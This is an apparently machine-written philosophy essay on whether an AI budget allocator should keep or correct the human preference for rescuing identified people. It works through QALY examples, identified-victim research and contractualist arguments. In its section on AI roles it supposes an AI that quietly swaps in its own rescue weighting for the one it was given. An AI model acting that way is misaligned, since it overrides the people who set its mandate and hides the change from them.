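# Should a Welfare-Maximizing AI Keep Human Rescue Exceptions?

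## What a rescue exception is and what a maximizer would do instead

People and public bodies often spend money to save a known person in immediate danger when it would do far more good elsewhere. A town may dig for days to reach a child in a well, or a health service may pay for a last-chance operation while a cheaper screening programme goes unfunded. Economists and ethicists have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly in the context of health budgets and safety rules. When an AI system helps divide such budgets, somebody has to decide whether it should copy the human habit or correct it.

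Suppose an allocator, human or machine, has £1 million. It can spend this on treating one named patient who will otherwise die within weeks, or on a prevention programme that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 4,000 for each of 10,000 people. Health economists compare such options in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent, such as two years at half health. The treatment gives the patient 20 QALYs, at £50,000 each. The programme prevents 10,000 × 1/4,000 = 2.5 deaths on average, and if each person it saves also gains 20 QALYs, it yields 50 QALYs at £20,000 each.

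A welfare maximizer allocates its resources to produce the greatest total expected well-being. Here it funds prevention, which yields 50 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), rather than the rescue, which gives the patient 20. Those 50 QALYs are the opportunity cost of the rescue, meaning the benefit lost by not spending the money on the best alternative. Choosing the rescue therefore leaves the population 30 QALYs worse off.

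The 2.5 averted deaths are an expected value, which nobody can guarantee. If the 10,000 risks are independent, the programme has about an 8 per cent chance of saving no one and about a 71 per cent chance of saving at least two people. The maximizer accepts this gamble because the expected number of lives saved is higher.

A welfare maximizer also gives no weight to how risk is spread among people. Hammitt and Treich point out in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007) that learning who faces more risk and who faces less does not change total expected utility. It does change the total economists get by adding up what each person would pay, or accept, for the change in risk. An AI that ranked projects by summed willingness to pay could therefore favour some rescues without being instructed to, and it would not be maximizing welfare.

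A rescue exception is a departure from maximization that favours people in immediate, visible danger. Its size is given by the rescue premium, w, where a unit of benefit from a rescue counts w times as much as a unit from any other source. At w = 1 there is no exception. The patient's treatment scores 20w and the programme still scores 50, so the two tie at w = 2.5 and the treatment scores higher above that. The break-even value is always the rescue's cost per QALY divided by that of the best alternative, here £50,000 over £20,000.

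Premiums of this size exist in practice. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (Charlton, 2021) studies NICE, the body that recommends which treatments the health service in England should fund. At that time NICE generally accepted treatments costing up to £20,000–£30,000 per QALY, but it raised the limit to £100,000 for certain drugs for very rare diseases, and to £300,000 where the health gain was particularly large. Even the smallest of these gaps, between £30,000 and £100,000, gives a w of just over 3, although NICE says it cannot make exceptions for rescue.

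### Origins of the idea

The American economist Thomas Schelling drew the basic distinction in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, in a passage that Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) reprint in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*. In his example, a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and the post office is swamped with small donations for her. But when people hear that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise slightly, hardly anyone gives money. The girl's life is an identified life because people know who she is before they decide whether to help. The lives that better hospitals would save are statistical lives, because some people in a group are expected to be saved but nobody knows which ones. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life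 (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) recounts that Schelling's own aim was to evaluate public safety projects without pricing any particular person's life, so he asked what a small cut in the risk of death is worth to the people who face that risk.

The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen named the pull towards the girl in *Bentham in a box* (1986). He had worked on technology assessments, which weigh a medical technology's effects against its cost, and he noticed that the people doing them could follow the figures except when the treatment kept dying patients alive. He called this barrier the rule of rescue, the felt imperative to save identifiable people facing avoidable death, whatever the cost. Jonsen granted that the imperative has great moral significance, but he also wrote, in lines that Charlton quotes, that it seems to grow into "a compulsion, more instinctive than rational". Writers have disagreed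 ever since about whether the rule only describes how people react or is also one they should follow.

One of Jonsen's own examples was an artificial heart that might give about 25,000 people a year four extra years of life. Nobody could have listed those people in advance, so knowing who would be saved can hardly be the reason such a treatment is hard to refuse. This suggests that "rescue" covers several things.

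### Five features that rescue cases mix

The patient in the £1 million example is known. She is close to death, death is about the worst outcome there is, she bears all the risk, and people can see her. Any of these features might make her hard to turn away, and an argument that justifies favouring one may not justify favouring the others. Comparing pairs of cases that differ in a single feature separates their effects. In each pair here, the cost and the expected benefit are equal, so a maximizer has no preference, and anyone who does have one is responding to the feature.

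Two versions of a hospital case differ only in identifiability, meaning whether anyone knows who is in danger. In both, a patient has swallowed a slow poison and will die on the same day without help. In the first version, the staff know that it is the man in bed 12. In the second, they know only that it is exactly one of the hundred patients on the ward, but they can save that patient by giving everyone a harmless antidote, for the same total price as treating the man in bed 12.

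It is hard to say why a victim's being identifiable should matter. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, observe that knowing a person's identity cannot be necessary, since one must save a drowning child even if the child is a stranger. Being able to single someone out does not seem to be enough either. People in Calcutta can single out the malnourished children they walk past, yet most regard giving to them as charity rather than a duty. Rulli and Millum conclude that what bioethicists call identifiability amounts to salience, which is a fact about the observer's attention and no reason to favour anybody. This is slightly overstated as psychology. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, found that people were more willing to compensate strangers for lost money once the losers had been determined, even when they were given no personal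 details. Their result does not bear on whether identification alone carries moral weight.

Rulli and Millum suspect that visibility is the real influence, so it needs its own pair of cases. Two children are trapped in two wells. Rescuers know both names, and both children have the same number of hours left, but only one well has a television crew. The example is based on Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours in a well in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 in donations in the following months. Jenni and Loewenstein remark that favouring the more familiar victim as a policy would let media coverage decide who gets aid, and it is hard to find anyone who defends that outright. März, Holm and Schlander (2021), in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, suggest that seeing current Covid patients also led the public and officials to think of future patients,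 whom nobody could yet name, as if they too were identified.

Two patients could differ only in how imminent their deaths are. Both are named, and both must start treatment this month for it to work. Treatment gives each of them 20 QALYs, but untreated, one dies next month and the other in five years. The deadline has to be the same for both, because otherwise even a maximizer would treat the first patient now and the second later. The philosopher Weyma Lübbe, whom März and colleagues discuss, thinks the two cases are equally urgent, because our sense of urgency comes from the last moment at which someone can still act, not from the nearness of death. Her example is a melanoma that has not yet spread, where it would make no sense to call treatment a rescue only once the patient needs intensive care. Her view also extends the exception to some prevention, and März and colleagues use it to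 count measures that protected the very old from Covid as rescues. It does not obviously cover the prevention programme in the £1 million example, since Lübbe has in mind the probable death of an identified person, and nobody in the programme faces more than a slight extra risk.

Severity is how bad things get for the person without help, which is different from how soon they need it. Solberg, Barra and colleagues (2023), in *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady*, mention a hypothermic finger, which may need treatment at once but is not a grave condition, and the nerve disease ALS, which is very grave but not urgent. To isolate severity, a comparison must also keep the size of the benefit fixed, since a maximizer already counts that. Suppose two patients both need treatment this week. Without it, one will die and lose 20 years in full health, while the other will live for 40 years at half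 health. Each stands to gain 20 QALYs, so someone who favours the first cares about severity as well as benefit.

The last feature is concentration of risk on one person. Most of this example comes from Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*. A mine can rescue one trapped miner who is otherwise sure to die, or spend the money on safety measures that lower the risk of death by almost one percentage point for each of 100 other miners. In expectation, either choice saves about one life. To keep the other features equal, suppose that the payroll lists all 101 names and that the hundred go underground this afternoon. The remaining difference is that one person has everything at stake and the others have a little each. Stefánsson argues that a gain in the chance of survival is worth more, morally, to someone whose chance is low, which would favour the trapped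 miner. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* similarly rejects identifiability as the explanation of rescue duties and appeals in part to a duty towards people at high risk of an early death.

How concentrated a risk is can depend on how one draws the group. Jenni and Loewenstein note that 120 deaths a year among the millions who fly are a small share of travellers, while 120 deaths in one crash are everyone aboard. They doubt that it makes sense to treat a disease that kills all of the susceptible tenth of a population differently from one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. Looking at each person's own chances, as Stefánsson does, avoids the arbitrary choice of group but raises the question of whose information fixes the chances. On the poisoned ward, one patient in fact carries the entire risk, but on the available evidence each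 of the hundred carries a 1 per cent risk. A blood test that identified the patient would concentrate the risk on the evidence too, without changing anything about the poison. Identifiability and concentration are therefore separate features, but both can depend on what is known.

In the £1 million example, the two options differ in four of the five respects. Severity is the same, since the programme also prevents deaths. Defending the patient by citing the gravity of her situation therefore does not distinguish her from the two or three people the programme would save.

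### Easy rescue and priority to the worse off

A rescue premium is different from the ordinary duty to help when helping requires little sacrifice, though the two are easy to confuse. The usual statement of that duty, which Rulli and Millum give, is that someone who can prevent a serious harm to another person with minimal sacrifice must do so. The standard example is a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and would only spoil her clothes by helping. A welfare maximizer would also save the child, because the child's life matters more than the clothes, so the example gives no reason to set w above 1.

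The £1 million case is different because the passer-by gives up something of her own, whereas the allocator gives up 50 QALYs that would have gone to other people, some of whom will die early as a result. Rulli and Millum accept that an institution with obligations to everyone it serves has a duty to rescue, but only when the rescue is cost-effective, because going further would be unfair to its other members. The literature does not always distinguish the terms. For example, Solberg and colleagues cite a definition of the rule of rescue that covers only people one can save "at reasonable cost or risk to oneself", which roughly describes the pond case.

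Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. In Stefánsson's illustration, Ann is at welfare level 50 and Bob is at 40, so ten extra units do more moral good if they go to Bob. The extra weight depends on how badly off Bob is, not on whether anyone knows his name or whether he is in danger today.

Whether this view favours the patient depends on whether one applies it to final outcomes or to people's prospects. Ex post evaluation judges an option by the final distributions of well-being it may produce, each weighted by its probability. On this approach, the people who will die without the programme end up as badly off as the patient would (if they are of similar age), so the extra weight applies to both sides and prevention keeps its lead of 2.5 to 1. Ex ante evaluation judges an option by each person's prospects before the outcome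 is known. The patient's prospects are far worse than anyone else's, so priority to the worse off counts in her favour. A prioritarian AI could therefore favour either the patient or prevention, and it might do so without a rescue exception.

### What an AI could do about it

There are five main answers to what an AI should do with the exception. The AI could correct the exception by setting w to 1, on the ground that it leads to worse health and more deaths and rests on features like salience that have no moral weight. It could keep the exception because a person facing near-certain death has a stronger claim to help than anyone facing a risk of 1 in 4,000, however many people face that risk. It could keep the exception because rescues raise well-being by reinforcing people's belief that their community places great value on life, as McKie and Richardson argue in *The rule of rescue* (2003).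 It could keep the exception because the public may choose to spend its own money on rescues, whether or not that is wise. Or it could hedge, weighting each of these views by how credible it is.

The answer from consequences differs from the others because someone who accepts it still wants to maximize welfare, but thinks that 20 QALYs undercounts the benefit of the rescue. If the rescue also gives everyone else reassurance worth 30 QALYs, its value equals that of prevention at w = 1.

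The AI's job also matters. An AI that advises lays out the options and leaves the choice to a person. It can report that the rescue forgoes 30 QALYs and makes sense only if a QALY from a rescue is worth at least 2.5 others, and a minister can still decide to treat the patient. An AI that decides under a mandate makes the choice itself, but uses a w that someone else has set. Given w = 3, it scores the rescue at 60 against 50 and pays for the treatment. If it quietly used w = 1 instead, it would be overriding its instructions, however good its reasons. An AI that sets its own objective has to choose w itself. "Correct or preserve?" is a question about the AI's own values only in this last role, and is mainly a question for the people in charge in the other two.

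Human analysts have faced a very similar problem. Banzhaf describes how the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 1949 to plan a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's team compared over 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers and recommended swarms of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, partly because the calculation gave no weight to the crews' lives. The generals, many of them former pilots, were furious. RAND's economists disagreed about the remedy. Charles Hitch and Roland McKean wanted analysts to act as advisers, showing officials the trade-off between lives and dollars and letting them choose a point on it. An earlier paper by Armen Alchian and five colleagues, including Hitch, also left that choice to the military, but urged analysts to find out what exchange rate between lives and dollars the military would accept and build it into the design, which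 comes close to a mandate.

The original bombing study is the nearest thing here to an AI that sets its own objective. The RAND team could not see how to put a number on the crews' lives and left them out, which in effect valued them at zero, though nobody seems to have decided that a crew was worth nothing. Similarly, an allocator that nobody has given a rescue premium will run with w = 1, whether or not anyone intended it.

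## The case for correcting the exception

To choose w = 1 on purpose, and not merely by default, someone needs a reason to think that the human preference for rescue is a mistake. The usual reason is a debunking argument, which is an argument that a moral judgement deserves less trust because its cause does not track anything morally relevant. For rescue, it has two premises and two inferences:

1. People favour rescues because the victims are vivid and their plight is distressing.
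2. Vividness and distress do not track moral importance.
3. The preference for rescue is therefore weak evidence that there is a moral reason to favour rescues.
4. An allocator without those reactions should therefore not copy the preference.

An example with probabilities illustrates step 3. Suppose an official is 30 per cent confident, before she considers how people react, that there is a moral reason to favour rescues. She thinks people would favour rescues with probability 0.95 if there were such a reason and 0.9 if there were not, because distress would lead them to do so either way. When she learns that people do favour rescues, her confidence rises only to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 31 per cent. Debunking the preference removes evidence for the exception without providing evidence against it, so step 4 also needs the claim that there is no other good reason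 to keep the exception.

Tony Hope, a medical ethicist at Oxford, defended a claim of this kind in 2001. He considered six reasons for giving identifiable patients priority over unidentifiable ones, rejected all six, and concluded that health services should not use the rule of rescue. His argument depends on there being no other good reasons, and people have since proposed more, such as Stefánsson's argument about people whose chance of survival is low. Hope also argued only against priority for identifiable people, and identifiability is just one of the features that rescue cases combine.

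The general form of the argument comes mostly from the philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer discussed the finding that most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. In brain scans, Greene and others had found more activity in areas linked to emotion when people considered cases like pushing. Singer argued that our ancestors could only harm each other at close range, so we inherited a strong reaction to pushing people and none to pulling a switch. He thought it made no moral difference that one way of killing is older than another.

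Greene had already made a similar point about helping in *From neural “is” to moral “ought”* (2003). Most people think it would be wrong to leave a bleeding stranger by the road to protect their car's leather seats, but not to ignore a letter asking for money to save lives abroad. Greene suggested that humans evolved to respond to needs in front of them because their ancestors could not help distant strangers. A child in a well is closer to the needs such a reaction evolved for than a 1 in 4,000 reduction in risk is.

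### What makes people give

The first premise is a psychological claim. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports its best-known test, in which 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 each for an unrelated survey and then received a letter asking them to donate to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others gave statistics about hunger in Africa. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. With the lesson, the average gift for Rokia was only $1.36, and the average after the statistics was $1.26, hardly higher than without it.

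Small and colleagues wanted to check that the lesson had not simply hinted that people give Rokia too much, so they reworded it for another group to say that people react less to statistics. The new wording made no significant difference. In a further experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's description cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In the final experiment, people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave her less than people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby". Neither exercise changed how much people gave when they read statistics instead.

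All this fits the idea that an emotional reaction drives the preference and that thinking weakens it, but the participants' reports of their feelings fit less well. In the first experiment, ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly between people who read about Rokia and people who read the statistics (p = .18). Feelings did predict gifts better among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of .55, against .33 to .39 in the other groups), but this is weak support for the emotional account.

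Small and Loewenstein's experiment on compensating strangers for lost money is harder to explain by vividness. Among its 76 students, those who had kept their $10 gave a loser $3.42 on average if they had already drawn the loser's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it. Outside the laboratory, 234 people could give up to $5 towards a house for a poor family. They gave $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the family from a list and $2.33 when it had yet to choose. Nobody in either experiment learned who the recipient was, so the difference cannot come from a face or a story. Small and Loewenstein suggest that a victim seems more real once selected.

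Jenni and Loewenstein had tested four possible causes: vividness, the certainty of the harm, the greater ease of assigning blame after the event, and the share of the relevant group that is in danger. Only the last had strong support. A girl in a well is a group of one, and all of that group will die without help. The share in danger reflects how concentrated the risk is, which Stefánsson and others think is morally relevant. If this concentration is the real cause, the debunker's first premise is wrong, and the debunker cannot take the second for granted.

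Other evidence makes it hard to believe that people are responding to a moral claim. In *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), Kogut and Ritov asked people to help either one sick child or a group of eight, with or without identifying details such as a picture. People gave considerably more to a single identified child than to a single unidentified one, but identification made little difference for the group. If being identified gave a child a stronger claim, each child in the identified group should have had one too.

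Larger studies have since cast doubt on the whole effect. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments, which had used just over a hundred students. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and analysed data from 1,835. Participants read about one child or eight who would die unless a fund-raiser reached $500,000 for a new drug, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Adding names, ages and pictures made no detectable difference for either one child or eight. However, the money was not real, and many participants chose the full $5, which could have hidden a difference between the groups.

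Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 results and found a correlation of .05 between identifying victims and helping them, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. When the appeal identified a single victim, the correlation was about .10, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same results and found signs that null results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated a correlation of .002. In their analysis, the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

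Maier and colleagues also ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia study. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as failed. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, and the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.3 per cent. The effect may still exist in special cases. *Giving farm animals a name and a face* (2024) reports that meat-eaters gave more real money to save a runaway calf from slaughter when the appeal identified it, though again only when there was a single calf.

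### What a weak effect does to the argument

Public bodies pay premiums for rescue, so there may be a bias to correct even if a name and a photograph hardly change what people give in donation experiments. NICE, for example, has higher limits for some rare diseases. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, by the philosopher Sean Sinclair, cites an estimate that a budget that buys 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis would buy 1,197 through campaigns to stop people smoking. Yet every patient who needs dialysis gets it. If nothing else explained the choice to fund dialysis, it would imply a w of about 120.

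Giving a few dollars after reading one letter is also a poor model of dividing a shared budget. In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, Erlandsson (2021) distinguishes weak helping effects, where people prefer one of two equally efficient projects, from strong ones, where they prefer the less efficient project. Only the strong form corresponds to a rescue exception. His ten studies, with 9,187 participants, also varied whether people judged one project alone, compared two, or had to choose between them. When people saw only one project, the proportion of victims it would save was the easiest thing to judge. A donor who reads a single appeal may therefore respond to that proportion, while an allocator who sees both projects can compare how many people each would save.

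The null results weaken the first premise. If identification barely affects people's choices, it cannot explain a premium of 3, let alone 120. Something else must explain it, perhaps the nearness of death, the severity of the harm, the concentration of risk or the amount of publicity. Some of these may matter morally. The null results equally weaken defenses of the exception that appeal to a common conviction that identified people count for more, because they suggest that the conviction is weak or absent. Both sides then have to argue about the other features of rescue.

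### Whether the psychology matters at all

The philosopher Selim Berker made a more basic objection in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He argued that the scientific findings in Singer's and Greene's arguments do not support their conclusions, which depend instead on a judgement that certain factors are morally irrelevant, and that brain scans do not provide this judgement. Similarly, a study of sympathy will not settle whether television coverage gives anyone a stronger claim. If we already know that it doesn't, we can reject a premium for it without knowing anything about sympathy.

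Berker is right about the second premise, which no experiment could establish. But the first premise is still useful, because people are often wrong about what they are responding to. An official may believe she funds a treatment because the patient's prognosis is grave. If she learns from records that she turns down equally grave cases that no newspaper has covered, she has reason, by her own standards, to distrust her decisions. The psychology helps her apply a moral judgement she already accepts.

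A further worry is that debunking might also undermine judgements a welfare maximizer cannot do without. The judgement that everyone's welfare counts equally has causes too, including upbringing and an evolved capacity for sympathy. Singer answered that reason supports the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, whereas the reluctance to push the stranger is left over from evolution. This is fairly convincing about impartiality, since natural selection would have favoured concern for relatives and allies over concern for strangers. It is less convincing about the badness of pain and death, because evolution shaped our aversion to both about as much as it shaped anything in us.

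In the case of rescue, the debunker can avoid most of this problem by making a narrower argument. Both sides agree that suffering and early death are bad, and disagree only about whether they matter more when somebody is watching. The debunker can challenge that extra weight without challenging the shared belief. But the debunker can then no longer claim that emotional judgements are unreliable in general, and has to show that each feature of rescue is irrelevant, which makes Berker's point harder to avoid.

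Sinclair still thinks some rescue intuitions are good evidence. He looks for cases where people act out of concern about harm, criticise those who do not, and criticise those who fail to criticise them. If people still do this with full information and time to reflect, he takes it as initial evidence of a valid moral principle and thinks anyone who disagrees must explain how so many people went wrong. The preference for Rokia does badly by this standard. A few sentences of information reduced the gap in gifts from $1.66 to 10 cents, and the replication found no preference to begin with. A preference for saving trapped miners might survive much more reflection, but these experiments did not test it.

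The lesson about Rokia also lowered the total that people gave. Small and colleagues write that insight "seems to breed callousness", and that nobody can say what the correct gift would have been. People's inconsistency does not show that they gave Rokia too much. The drop in giving matters little for an AI dividing a fixed budget, since the £1 million goes to prevention if it does not go to the patient. It matters more for an AI that advises donors, because donors may keep the money.

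But reasoning does not always have that result. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga, Greene, Singer and colleagues (2020) tested a written argument that combined Singer's drowning child with an evolutionary explanation of why people favour victims nearby. Its effect on donations did not differ significantly from that of an appeal with a picture of one child in need. The results may differ because this argument gave people a reason to help distant victims, while the lesson about Rokia only told them that their sympathy was uneven.

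### The unfairness of attention

Another argument against the exception does not depend on psychology. McKie and Richardson's *The rule of rescue* holds that fairness forbids discrimination on morally irrelevant grounds, and that being identifiable does not seem morally relevant. Sinclair quotes them asking why people who are "lucky enough or manipulative enough to attract media attention" should have a special claim on resources.

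Sinclair illustrates the unfairness with the panels in England that decide on funding for individual patients with exceptional needs. Suppose a panel approves a drug for one patient. A week later, officials publish general criteria for the same kind of case, under which a clinically identical patient cannot have the drug. He asks why, and they tell him they had met the other patient but not him. It is hard to imagine him accepting this, or to think that he should.

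Attention can also bring in prejudices that have nothing to do with need. *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy* concludes that attention is an ingredient of sympathy, so an editor's choice of story can affect who receives sympathy. In the experiment by Majumder and colleagues, American participants offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also offered less to the Russian children than to children they knew nothing about. Personal details can therefore leave a victim worse off than anonymity would.

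The fairness argument rules out extra weight for publicity, but it does not show that w should be 1. A health service could apply a w of 3 to every patient within weeks of death, whether or not anyone had heard of them. This policy would treat like patients alike, and the service would still choose the £1 million rescue over prevention. Rejecting extra weight for patients close to death requires a separate objection.

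### Features the argument may spare

The debunking argument is most convincing against visibility, because the causal explanation is plausible and hardly anyone defends favouring the more visible victim. It is almost as convincing against identifiability, unless a contractualist can show that a known person has a stronger complaint against being left to die. The debunker has more to prove against severity and imminence.

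Severity can matter to people even when they see no particular victim. In the early 1990s, the US state of Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for its public health plan. Surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, which are usually fatal without treatment, ranked just below splints for a jaw disorder and dental caps. The plan failed. David Hadorn, whose analysis Sinclair cites, blamed people's inability to stand by when an identified person's life is visibly threatened. But the list ranked conditions and treatments, not patients. Some readers may have pictured a patient, but a simpler explanation is that they thought preventing death should come before fixing teeth. That view may still be mistaken, since the surgery cost far more per patient.

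Imminence is a more mixed case. Small (2010) observes that chronic destitution seems to move people less than sudden devastation, so emotion may well explain part of the preference for urgent cases. But that emotion could be a response to a real difference. Sinclair argues that people who learn of their death at the last moment lose the chance to settle their affairs, say goodbye and come to terms with dying. He imagines two groups of 40-year-olds who will all die in a month. One group has known for twenty years and the other has just found out. He would rather give nine extra weeks to the people who have just found out than ten to those who have long known.

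A maximizer could agree if those nine weeks contained more well-being. Sinclair doubts that a calculation of well-being would capture their value, but accepts that perhaps none of us would give up years of life for the chance to prepare for death. He compares that chance to a decent funeral, which we owe to people even if they would not have given up life years for one. His concession weakens his case when budgets are tight. If patients would not give up their own life years for time to prepare, it is hard to see why a health service should give up other patients' life years to provide it.

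An AI that accepted the debunking argument might therefore correct only part of the exception. Suppose the public's premium is 3, because visibility doubles the weight of a rescue and imminence multiplies it by another 1.5. Removing the effect of visibility leaves w at 1.5, so the patient in the £1 million example scores 30 against 50 for prevention, and the AI funds prevention. If visibility multiplied the weight by only 1.1, removing its effect would leave w at about 2.7, and the AI would still choose the rescue. The experiments with Rokia and the sick children do not show which figure for visibility is closer to the truth, because they varied what people knew about the victims but not how soon the victims would die.

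## The case that the person in danger has a stronger claim

A defender of the rescue exception can accept most of the debunking argument, including the point that a name, a photograph or a television crew gives nobody a better claim to help. She may still think that the allocator should spend the £1 million on the patient, because the patient will die without it and nobody in the prevention group is in nearly as much danger. Prevention would produce 30 more QALYs, but no single person would lose 30 QALYs if the patient were treated, and the defender thinks that what matters is how much each person stands to lose.

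### Comparing complaints one by one

The best-known theory of this kind is contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes the theory's two main rules. First, people can object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, so nobody can object on behalf of a group or of total well-being. Second, nobody can reasonably reject a principle because of the burden it puts on them if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. A contractualist therefore looks for the strongest complaint any one person has against each option and chooses the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

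*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) repeats Scanlon's example of Jones, who has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. A welfare maximizer would leave Jones there if enough people were watching, but a contractualist would save him however many were watching, because no viewer would lose nearly as much as he would. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) uses a remark by C. S. Lewis to explain why contractualists refuse to add up small losses. If two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, neither feels twice as much pain, even though the room may contain twice as much.

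When the strongest complaints on the two sides are equal, Scanlon does favor the larger group, so a rescuer who can save either one stranger or two should save the two.

### Frick's argument for the patient

These rules leave open how strongly someone can complain about a risk of harm. The philosopher Johann Frick answered with ex ante contractualism, which judges complaints by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. To find the strength of a complaint about a risk, multiply the strength of a complaint about the harm by the probability of the harm. In the £1 million example, the patient loses 20 QALYs if the allocator funds prevention. If it treats her, each of the 10,000 others loses a 1 in 4,000 chance of gaining 20 QALYs. That chance is worth 20/4,000 = 0.005 QALYs, or a little under two days of healthy life. Her complaint is 4,000 times as strong as any of theirs, and a contractualist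 may not add theirs together. On this view, the allocator should therefore treat her, even though prevention does two and a half times as much good.

Rüger sets out how Frick defends this result. If we could either save Ann from certain death or lower Bob's risk of death from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, we should clearly help Ann. Now suppose we face a choice like the one in Stefánsson's mine, but the safety measures would lower the risk for each of the 100 other miners by the same two percentage points. Each of them has the same claim as Bob, and the other 99 miners' claims don't strengthen it. Frick concludes that we should rescue the trapped miner, even though the safety measures would save two lives on average.

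Frick argues separately for judging people by their prospects. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. Anyone who cared only about one child would pick the risky vaccine, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Frick would therefore give it to all of them, even though about 1,000 will die, because we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child on the information we had.

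This is a powerful argument, but it depends on the children's interests coinciding. In the £1 million example, people's interests conflict from the start, because the patient gains nothing from prevention. The case for treating her therefore has to rest on comparing Ann with Bob and on refusing to add together different people's claims.

### Judging complaints by the outcome

Ex post contractualism gives each complaint the strength it would have once the outcome was known. Someone who dies because nobody funded the prevention programme loses 20 QALYs, just as the patient would, and it makes no difference that nobody could have named him in advance. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, argues that the complaints are then equally strong, so the larger number of people should be saved, which favours prevention. He concludes that individual claims support the rule of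 rescue only if one ignores the ex post perspective, and that ignoring it without an independent reason begs the question.

Scanlon originally judged complaints ex post, but he later changed his mind and credited an early version of Frick's paper. The ex post approach makes almost any risky activity hard to justify. Planes will occasionally kill people on the ground, and a victim's complaint about that is far stronger than any traveller's complaint about having to stay at home. Verweij agrees that banning air travel for this reason would be absurd, but thinks a contractualist cannot explain why without adding up the small burdens on travellers. This seems too quick, because Frick's vaccination argument considers one child at a time, without adding anything up, and so may be the independent reason Verweij asks for.

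Ex post verdicts can also depend on who makes the decision. Steuwer imagines a chemical that would save every Californian from losing a little finger but give each of them a 1 in 40 million chance of death. Across the state's 40 million people, there is a 63 per cent chance that it would kill somebody, which may be enough to rule it out. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 people, the chance is only about 1 per cent, which may not be enough. Each county could then permissibly use the chemical when the state could not, although every resident would face the same risk either way. Similarly, an AI that allocated money for one hospital might have to reject risky preventive measures less often than one that worked for the whole health service.

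Rüger thinks that contractualists should keep the ex post approach but stop treating the expected outcome as certain. In Frick's mine, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that the safety measures would save at least two people. In the £1 million example, the programme has about a 71 per cent chance of saving at least two people and about a 20 per cent chance of saving exactly one. A contractualist who took these probabilities into account would probably still choose prevention, but would have to allow for the 8 per cent chance that the patient dies and the programme saves nobody.

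### Concentrated risk and spread-out benefits

Norman Daniels and Caspar Hare defended priority for identified people on other grounds. In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) rejects their arguments and Frick's.

Daniels thinks the concentration of risk matters morally. Suppose Alice will certainly die without help, and exactly one of four other women will die too, though nobody knows which. Each of the four therefore has a 75 per cent chance of living without help. A rescuer can save either Alice or the unknown woman. Daniels would save Alice, and he thinks the reason to do so grows stronger as more people share the other risk. In the £1 million example 10,000 people share it, so his argument strongly favours the patient.

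Żuradzki replies that fairness about chances can also count against an identified person. Suppose five men will all die unless a rescuer acts, and he can save either Anthony or one of the other four, without knowing which one. Saving Anthony leaves the others with no chance, while the alternative gives each of them a 25 per cent chance. If chances are goods that we should share out fairly, the rescuer should let Anthony die. So Daniels's principle does not favour identified people as such. This does less damage to the case for the patient, because the members of the prevention group already have excellent chances. Hare raised a more basic doubt about whether a chance of living has any value apart from living, since someone who dies is hardly better off for having had good odds.

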